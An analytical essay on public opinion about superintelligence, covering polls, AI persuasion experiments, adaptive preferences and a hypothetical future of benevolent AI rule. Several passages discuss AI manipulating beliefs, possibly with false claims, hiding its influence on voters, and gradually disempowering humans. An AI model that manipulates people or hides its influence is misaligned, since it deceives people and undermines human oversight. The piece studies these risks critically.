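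Most of this movement was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Zaller's theory of opinion would predict this if people were taking their cue from politicians, because committed partisans pay the most attention to what their leaders say and are the quickest to reject what the other side's leaders say. President Trump opposes slowing AI down and has called warnings about it a hoax. The largest one-year shift after 2023, five points in each party, came between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, when he returned to office.

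But Republican worry had already fallen by four points before that, and Democrats may have been reacting to something other than Trump. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 to 75 per cent in two years, while the Republican share stayed at about 70. The job market alone seems unlikely to have caused this difference, because Republicans work in the same market, but Democrats may have heard more about lay-offs from the news they follow.

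Party cues can change opinions. In experiments that Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare policy largely by which party they were told supported it, even when its content contradicted their usual views. Researchers could test whether the same is true of opinions about AI by giving people one proposal about superintelligence, attributing it at random to Trump or to a leading Democrat, and comparing the answers.

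Political leaders do not currently divide neatly by party on AI. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon have both called for federal action on it, and according to CBS News, the public's views in September did not closely follow party either. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. But in the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

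Polls have found different gaps between the parties on the most distant questions. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. In a Politico poll from mid-September, reported in The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, though 58 per cent on the left and 44 per cent on the right wanted a pause in development. Majorities in both parties still want humans to control AI, but this agreement may not last if party leaders begin to disagree about it.

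### Five essays and a placebo

Experiments that assign arguments to people at random can show whether those arguments change their minds. In 2016, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander ran one of the few such experiments about superintelligence rather than software people already use. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, reports that he asked readers to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth. Four argued that advanced AI could be dangerous. The fifth, the placebo, was about whether the universe is a computer simulation.

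Readers then rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. Average concern rose by half a point, and readers of each of the four AI essays were more concerned afterward than readers of the placebo. The four essays' effects did not differ reliably, though one essay was about a fifth as long as the others. Readers also became slightly more inclined to think that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8) and that it would defeat humanity if it did (from 6.8 to 7.1).

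When Alexander asked again a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. According to one commenter's count, 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey also took the second. The comparison with the placebo group makes a change in the general mood an unlikely explanation for the result. Another commenter reasonably suggested that readers may have been humouring a blogger they liked. Only about 2 per cent of the readers had never heard of the debate over AI risk, so their half-point shift is a poor guide to how somebody who has never thought about it would respond. Such a person might move much further, or stop reading after two paragraphs.

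All four essays argued that people should worry about AI. Nobody knows whether an equally good essay in favour of living under a benevolent AI would have moved readers half a point the other way.

### When the AI does the arguing

Ten years later, AI itself could persuade people, and it did so better than humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI, and rated it again. Others chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any drift in the ratings.

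| Who did the persuading | How many | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | several models | about 13 to 14 |

The human debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a £1,000 prize. For the second round, 43 of them got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The tool may have helped a little, but no individual, coached or not, did reliably better than the AI.

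The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It replied almost at once with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, persuasion tended to rise with the number of claims.

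True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and one with a professional fundraiser raised them by under 7 pence.

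Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in September 2026, 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also vanished when people chose again about four and a half months later.

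One conversation in ten months may be the wrong comparison, though, since many people now talk with a chatbot every day. If the effect faded at a steady rate, about 83 per cent of it would survive each month. Twelve monthly conversations that each added 12.9 points would then bring the total to

12.9 × (1 − 0.83¹²) ÷ (1 − 0.83) ≈ 68 points.

That estimate is far too high, because people would get bored, hear the other side or dig in, and the twelfth conversation would surely do less than the first. But whether twelve conversations would move someone by 3 points or 30 matters far more than whether the AI beats a debating champion in the first one.

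The experiments are strong evidence that AI can change people's opinions, because they used random assignment. They do not show that AI has changed opinions about AI, since the topics were ordinary British politics and the participants had agreed to a paid discussion with a median length of 14 minutes. An AI company could run the same experiment with its AI arguing that "AI systems should make the major decisions". Public opinion would then depend partly on a machine that stood to gain from the answer, or whose makers did.

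### Why persuasion might have a ceiling

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that even very capable AI would be extremely persuasive. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than others assume. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, want good reasons before they give up an important belief, and look for signs that a speaker is competent and means well. When they cannot check a claim and have no reason to trust its source, they tend to ignore it. Mercier reviews a long record of propaganda and advertising that mostly failed to change minds. In the research he discusses, even Nazi radio increased antisemitism mainly where it was already strong.

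On this account, greater intelligence makes a persuader more effective only up to a point. A superintelligence could find the best possible argument for a conclusion, but the listener still has to follow it. If she can't, she has to decide whether to trust the AI, and its intelligence alone gives her no reason to. If a stranger made a brilliant argument for handing over her savings, for example, she might only become more wary.

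The fading in Hackenburg's experiments fits Mercier's view well. So does the success of supplying information, because people who respond to reasons should shift their views when given 37 of them. The false claims are a problem for his view, because participants didn't notice them and found them just as convincing. Their vigilance did little against a fluent partner whose claims they had no time to check. Mercier could answer that participants had little at stake in a 14-minute chat about a policy, and that people may take more care over a decision that affects their own lives.

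On Mercier's account, an AI could also become very persuasive by honestly earning trust, without any superhuman skill at rhetoric. If an AI had given a woman good advice about her health, her taxes and her roof for fifteen years, she would be sensible to believe it about things she could not check.

### A weekend to think about it

People may also change their opinions when they have time to think, information and others to discuss the issue with. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing papers, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if it had looked into the issue.

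Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on generative AI for Meta in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, majorities in all four countries thought that AI had a positive effect, and that it was acceptable for chatbots to behave in human-like ways as long as users knew what they were talking to. Meta makes chatbots and had picked the subject. Participants discussed how a company's product should treat its users, so they never had to consider whether an AI should have power over them.

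In 2019, two British citizens' juries considered the trade-off between how accurate an AI system is and how well its decisions can be explained. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but for recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. The final votes don't show how much the discussion changed the jurors' minds, and 36 people are too few to represent the country. Still, the jurors were willing to accept unexplained decisions when the aim was obvious and a hospital remained responsible for the result. People kept as pets by a superintelligent AI could not count on either condition.

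The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, held a Pro-Human Assembly in 2026. The organiser of such a meeting can influence participants' opinions by choosing the question, the experts and the order in which people hear them. Meta, which had the opposite interest, could have done the same when it ran a meeting in 2023.

A fairer test would divide one random sample into three groups. A campaign against superintelligence would design the programme for the first group's meetings, an AI company would design the second's, and the third group would only answer the questionnaires. If opinions in the first two groups moved in the same direction and those in the third did not, deliberation itself would probably be the reason. If opinions in the first two groups moved apart, each group would have learned mainly what its hosts wanted it to learn.

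## Would people come to approve of such a future, and would their approval justify it?

No one polled about superintelligence has lived under it. People who had done so for forty years might like it much better than people now expect to, and approval could grow in four ways. People might learn that the arrangement works better than they feared. They might get used to it, as people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. Those who remember self-rule might die, leaving only people who have never known it. Finally, the AI might shape what people want.

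If people come to approve of living as an AI's pets because they have learned something, their approval is evidence that the arrangement is good. But habit, generational change or a persuasive AI could make people approve of a bad arrangement almost as easily as a good one, and a poll would show the same rise in approval whatever the cause.

Public opinion can change a great deal as one generation replaces another, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who remember self-rule oppose the AI's rule, but only 10 per cent of people born later do. Once people born later make up half the population, opposition will have fallen from 80 to 45 per cent.

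Communism seems to have changed what East Germans wanted from a government. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln reported in 2007 that East Germans were more likely than West Germans to think the state should provide for people, and estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. But East Germans also helped bring down the communist state they had grown up in, so a system can change what people want without making them loyal to it.

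### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm began charging drivers to enter and leave the city centre in January 2006, although its mayor had promised before the previous election that there would be no tolls. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares percentages from six surveys that asked residents how they would vote in a referendum on the charge, excluding those who didn't know.

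| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | Four months after the charge became permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Established | 67% |
| 2011 | Established | 68% |

Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22 per cent, and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent. But people's beliefs about the charge's effects hardly changed over these years, so seeing the benefits does not seem to explain the rise in support. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among those who thought the charge did nothing to congestion, and it rose from 15 to 53 per cent among the drivers who paid most often. Some residents may have learned that their fears were exaggerated, but Eliasson doubts that this could explain such a large rise in every group. He gives more weight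 to status quo bias and to a change in how politicians and the public thought about the charge. The share of newspaper articles that were favourable also rose, from 3 to 42 per cent.

Many residents also forgot they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29 per cent said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When a 2007 survey asked about 2006, only 13 per cent said so. People living under an AI might likewise sincerely but wrongly say they had always been happy with it.

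Getting used to a congestion charge does not guarantee lasting approval. Gothenburg introduced one in 2013, and support rose there as well. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) attributes the rise mainly to status quo bias. Support then began to fall while Stockholm's was still rising. In 2014, 57 per cent of Gothenburg's voters opposed the charge in a referendum, but the vote was only advisory and the city kept it. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support slipped slightly after the authorities revised the systems, which suggests that some people who had accepted the original terms did not accept the new ones.

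### Test-tube babies and modified maize

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is a better example of people learning. In 1969, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought making test-tube babies was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first such baby, was born on 25 July 1978. Less than two weeks later, Gallup surveyed 2,684 Americans and found that 60 per cent favoured the procedure and 28 per cent opposed it (Kiefer, 2003, *Gallup Brain*). Fifty-three per cent said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one.

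Habit cannot explain approval that came so quickly. Some doctors had doubted that IVF could produce a normal baby, and Brown's birth showed that it could. But the two polls used different questions, and Gallup's mentioned couples who could not otherwise have children, so the change in opinion may have been smaller than it looks. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, argues that people who want the public to accept cloning and designer babies have distorted this history, and that the first reaction to Brown's birth was joy.

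Approval seems to have grown more slowly after that. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001. In Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, from May 2024, 82 per cent called the procedure morally acceptable, but only 49 per cent said the same about destroying the frozen embryos it creates. Many people therefore accepted IVF without accepting everything that came with it.

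Europeans did not come to accept genetically modified food in the same way. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* surveyed 30,800 people in 32 countries. According to Nanowerk's summary, opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one, and support had tended to fall since 1996. Attitudes depended on how biotechnology was used. Pincock's *More Europeans back biotech* describes an earlier survey in which optimism about medical uses rose sharply while most countries remained hostile to modified crops.

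People thought genetically modified food was unsafe and unnatural, and unlike couples who had a child through IVF, shoppers saw no benefit from it. Few Europeans had knowingly eaten it, so they may have lacked the experience that changes minds. But Americans had been eating it since the 1990s, and in a 2018 Pew poll 49 per cent of them still thought it was worse for health than other food.

A benevolent AI would be more like IVF than genetically modified maize, because people could see its large benefits. If it cured a child's leukaemia, her parents would have learned something important about the AI. Approval would therefore probably rise, at least while the benefits were new.

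### When nobody can undo the change

These cases differ from the pet scenario, in which nobody could switch off the AI or ignore it. Stockholm switched off its congestion charge before the referendum of September 2006, and residents voted 53 per cent in favour of bringing it back. A couple who disapproved of IVF could ignore it.

Lists of reforms that people came to accept also tend to leave out the ones they got rid of. Americans repealed Prohibition after less than fourteen years, and Britain abandoned its poll tax after about three. A policy's survival is some evidence that people tolerate it only if they have the power to abolish it, which they would not have under an AI's rule.

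Being unable to undo a change may even make people like it more. Eliasson cites research by Jens Schade and Markus Baum, who found that people viewed road charges more favourably if they believed the charges were inevitable. In a 2002 study by the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, photography students chose one of two of their own prints to keep, and those who could not swap it afterwards liked it more than those who could. If the same is true of governments, people would approve more of an AI they could not remove than of an equally good one they could, so their approval would be weaker evidence that the AI was governing well.

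### When machines make the culture

The AI might not need to persuade anyone directly, because people get many of their values from the culture around them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the modern Western belief in individual freedom, which many earlier societies would have found wrong or incomprehensible. If AI changes the culture, people could sincerely want a life that their grandparents would have refused.

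"Gradual Disempowerment" treats beliefs, customs and art as competing to spread. Until now, they have all needed people to adopt them and pass them on. A good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes helped the community that used it, and other people copied it. A custom that ruined its community usually disappeared along with the community. Duvenaud's example, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as believing in no violence and no sex. Plenty of harmful customs survived, but this process limited the damage somewhat.

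AI could weaken this limit because it can pass on culture too. Once machines write most of the stories, teach most of the children and talk mainly to one another, an idea can spread because it is easy for machines to process and repeat, even if it does nothing for people. A small and largely harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting, though nobody planned this.

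People could lose their influence over human culture even if that culture survived. Kulveit and colleagues compare this milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. In the pet scenario, human painters and novelists could thrive while machines determined what most people believed.

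People might come to believe that humans deserve no special treatment. Critics of how people treat animals use "speciesism" to mean favouring one species merely because it is one's own. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the parts of society most interested in growth could come to see humans as "meddlesome parasites", call their claim to a large share of resources speciesist, and make it illegal in practice to argue for that claim. He expects the pressure on people's opinions to be strongest while humans still have votes or a veto, because anyone who wanted their resources would first have to change their minds. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* mention a similar worry, that aligning AI with humanity may become unpopular.

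Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote a response to the paper, objected that if people still have most of the money, AI will make the culture that people want to buy. Duvenaud accepts that machines might always find it profitable to entertain humans, but he fears that a far larger machine culture could overrun this market. Davidson's objection is strong as long as humans remain the main customers, but in the pet scenario they would not be. A benevolent AI might still protect human culture, but it would have to decide which parts were worth protecting.

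### Falling for the machine

There are already early signs that people will take an AI's side. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model protested so loudly that the company brought it back. Duvenaud regards this as an early case of people demanding resources for an AI. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months later.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a set of interviews with 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI, suggests how such loyalties work. When a company tightened its safety rules and a companion began refusing intimate conversation, most participants blamed the company or its regulators, not the companion. Four of the 16 wondered whether they might one day share a reality with their companion outside the computer, or firmly believed it. These participants cannot represent the public, but if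 many people came to see an AI as a partner whom human overseers were mistreating, they might want the overseers to have less control.

People can form these impressions quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already had AI companions. By the third week, participants saw the chatbot in much the same way as their own companion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that the effects of these relationships depend on dose and exposure. Each week, participants rated how connected they felt to an AI and how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. At the end, they learned that the servers would be shut down, and they could either say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. A child in the pet scenario would have far more exposure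 than any of these participants, because she could talk to the AI all her life.

Support for AI rights is fairly widespread if people assume that the AI can feel. When Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that they were confident of this, about 49 per cent of the public and 35 per cent of AI researchers said they would give an AI "computing rights". *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient. However, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that people routinely exclude AI from the beings whose interests count, though they care more when an AI seems human-like or independent.

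These studies are weak evidence about whether people would approve of AI rule, because someone who wants an AI to have rights may still not want it to run the country, just as people who campaign for animals do not want to obey them. But the studies show that an AI can gain people's sympathy without arguing for anything, and sympathy may last longer than the effect of one persuasive conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), however, claims that even short conversations can have lasting effects on moral values.

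### Sour grapes

If people did come to approve, we would still have to decide how much their approval counted. The political theorist Jon Elster took up this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to limited options. It stops wanting the grapes without choosing to or noticing the change, and this makes its situation easier to bear. By contrast, Elster thinks that people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as a Stoic might, can still have preferences that are their own.

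Elster also suggests a way to tell adaptation from learning. If a villager moves to the city and comes to prefer it because she now knows both, she should still prefer it after she moves back. If she goes back to preferring the village, she was probably just adjusting to wherever she lived. Stockholm's trial of the charge came close to this test. Residents had the charge for seven months, went without it for about seven weeks, and then voted for it at roughly the level of support found in April. Seven weeks is short, but their support does not seem to have depended on the charge being in force.

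The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether society treats them justly. She draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who described a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48 per cent of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although women there were generally worse off. Some of the widows had apparently learned to expect so little that they no longer thought poor health worth mentioning.

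Nussbaum therefore lists things that everyone should be able to do, whatever they have come to want. The list includes living a healthy life, playing, forming attachments and taking part in political choices. A benevolent AI could make most of these possible, but it could not give people real political control. Nussbaum thinks everyone should have the option to vote, even those who would rather not use it, so the contentment of people who had never had that option would not satisfy her.

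Critics reply that this can show contempt for people's judgement. The philosopher Uma Narayan wrote in 2002 about women in a religious community in Delhi who lived in seclusion and veiled themselves in public. They knew that this limited their education and freedom of movement, but they also valued the standing it gave them. Dismissing their view as adaptation would ignore their reasons. Adjusting to limits can also be sensible, as when a man of fifty gives up his dream of being an Olympic gymnast.

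This objection is a good reason to ask people why they approve before discounting what they say. Their answers are less helpful, though, if the AI taught them which reasons to find convincing. Unlike Narayan's women, who could name what they were giving up, someone born into the pet scenario might not know what they were missing.

The decision to begin living this way raises a difficulty that the philosopher L. A. Paul describes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul imagines someone who can become a vampire, as all her friends have. They all say it is wonderful, and none would go back. But she cannot know what being a vampire is like until she becomes one, and that will change what she cares about. Her friends' enthusiasm may mean that being a vampire is good, or only that becoming one makes people like it. Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child.

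Paul suggests that people can still choose such a change rationally if they want to discover who they will become. That might be enough for a person deciding for herself, but it is much harder to defend choosing the change for everybody else, including children who will never have an earlier self to compare with.

### Moral progress seen from the present

People sometimes defend handing control to AI by arguing that people today should not fix their values, because if people had done so a thousand years ago, none of the moral progress since would have happened. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this argument rests on "a moral optical illusion". Suppose that moral outlooks drift steadily in one direction, and that each generation judges the others by how far their outlooks are from its own. With invented scores, the result looks like this.

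| Year | Moral outlook | Distance as judged in 2000 | Distance as judged in 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 1900 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 2000 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 2100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 2200 | 100 | 40 | 0 |

People in 2000 see two centuries of improvement behind them and might expect it to continue, but by their own standards things get worse from then on. People in 2200, judging by their own standards, see four centuries of improvement. A generation that loved living under AI would likewise see its ancestors' worries as an outgrown prejudice.

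Wiblin replied that this assumes there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If such facts exist, as moral realists believe, morality may be more like science, where fixing everyone's beliefs in the year 1000 would have been a mistake because later beliefs were closer to the truth. Duvenaud answered that even if realists are right, an AI civilisation might not care about moral truth. He expects competition to select for growth instead, so people who had found the truth would still need to protect it.

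Duvenaud's argument shows that history would look like moral progress whether or not any had occurred, so the appearance of progress is no evidence for it. Moral progress may still have happened, but a realist needs other evidence, such as signs that people changed their minds because they had discovered something. For example, Europeans stopped executing witches partly because they stopped believing in witchcraft, not just because their tastes changed. By that standard, later approval of an AI ruler should count for more if people had learned something about the arrangement that their grandparents did not know.

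Duvenaud is willing to let AI make the decisions eventually, as long as humans would approve of them on reflection if asked. This condition is reasonable, but people raised by an AI might very easily approve of its decisions.

### Ninety-five per cent

Suppose that in 2150 a million adults, all born under the AI's rule, vote by secret ballot on whether to keep it, and 950,000 vote yes. Most of them almost certainly prefer their way of life, but whether the vote makes it acceptable depends partly on how they came to prefer it.

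One test is whether the AI manipulated them. It need not have lied, since it could have chosen their stories and gently rewarded contentment. All parents shape their children too, so shaping alone cannot disqualify the vote. What matters is whether the voters would have approved even if the arrangement were bad for them. Suppose that an outsider begins by thinking it equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good arrangement would win a vote this large 90 per cent of the time. If a bad one would do so only 10 per cent of the time, the result should raise her confidence that it is good to

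(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90 per cent.

If the AI's schooling would produce the same result 90 per cent of the time whether the arrangement was good or bad, a voter who began 50 per cent confident that it was good should stay at 50 per cent. Voters could look for signs of the schooling's influence by comparing people taught by humans with people taught by machines. If 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other voted yes, they should be suspicious. But an AI that wanted to hide its influence could probably make the groups match.

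The voters should also know what the alternatives are like. They could read about democracy, but they would have no experience of governing anything important. Amish teenagers face a similar choice when they decide whether to be baptised. Many first live under looser rules for a few years, and roughly 85 per cent or more then join the church. Their choice means more because they have seen something of the world outside, though it would mean more still if they had stayed in school past about fourteen and could leave the community without risking the loss of their families. People in 2150 could get comparable experience only if the AI let some of them govern themselves on a reserve for ten years or so. If most of those people came back and voted yes, they would have passed something like Elster's test.

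The result would be much more convincing if people had a real way out. Elster argued that if somebody is free to have a thing and free not to have it, necessity cannot explain why she wants it. The 50,000 people who voted against the arrangement would need somewhere to go, and a majority would need to be able to end it. If the AI would stay in charge even after losing, the vote is only an opinion poll of a million people. A benevolent AI might promise to respect the result, but the voters would still be relying on its goodwill.

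Finally, people might have approved beforehand. Suppose 70 per cent of the voters' great-grandparents, who had grown up governing themselves, agreed to the arrangement after a long and open debate. The AI had not yet begun to rule, so its rule could not have created their approval. But they could not consent for people who were not yet born, and the other 30 per cent never agreed. If people approve strongly both beforehand and afterwards, each approval partly makes up for what the other lacks. If 70 per cent of the great-grandparents had voted no and the AI had taken power anyway, the later vote would look much more like the vampires' enthusiasm.

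Stockholm would have failed this test, since only 34 per cent supported the congestion charge just before it began, yet few people think the city did anything terrible. It could reasonably go ahead because it could reverse the charge later. Approval beforehand therefore matters most when a decision can't be reversed, as in the pet scenario, where the AI by definition holds all decisive power.

Failing these tests would not make it right to take the arrangement away from 950,000 people who like it. A court may let a girl who was stolen as a baby stay with the family she has come to love, and still convict the people who stole her. Similarly, the vote of 2150 could be a good reason to leave the AI in charge without making it right to have put it in charge.

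A benevolent AI that wanted a better answer could follow Stockholm's example and switch itself off for a few years before the vote, so that people would know both ways of life when they chose. But if the AI could take its power back whenever it liked, people would not really have governed themselves during those years. If it could not, they would have stopped being pets before they voted.
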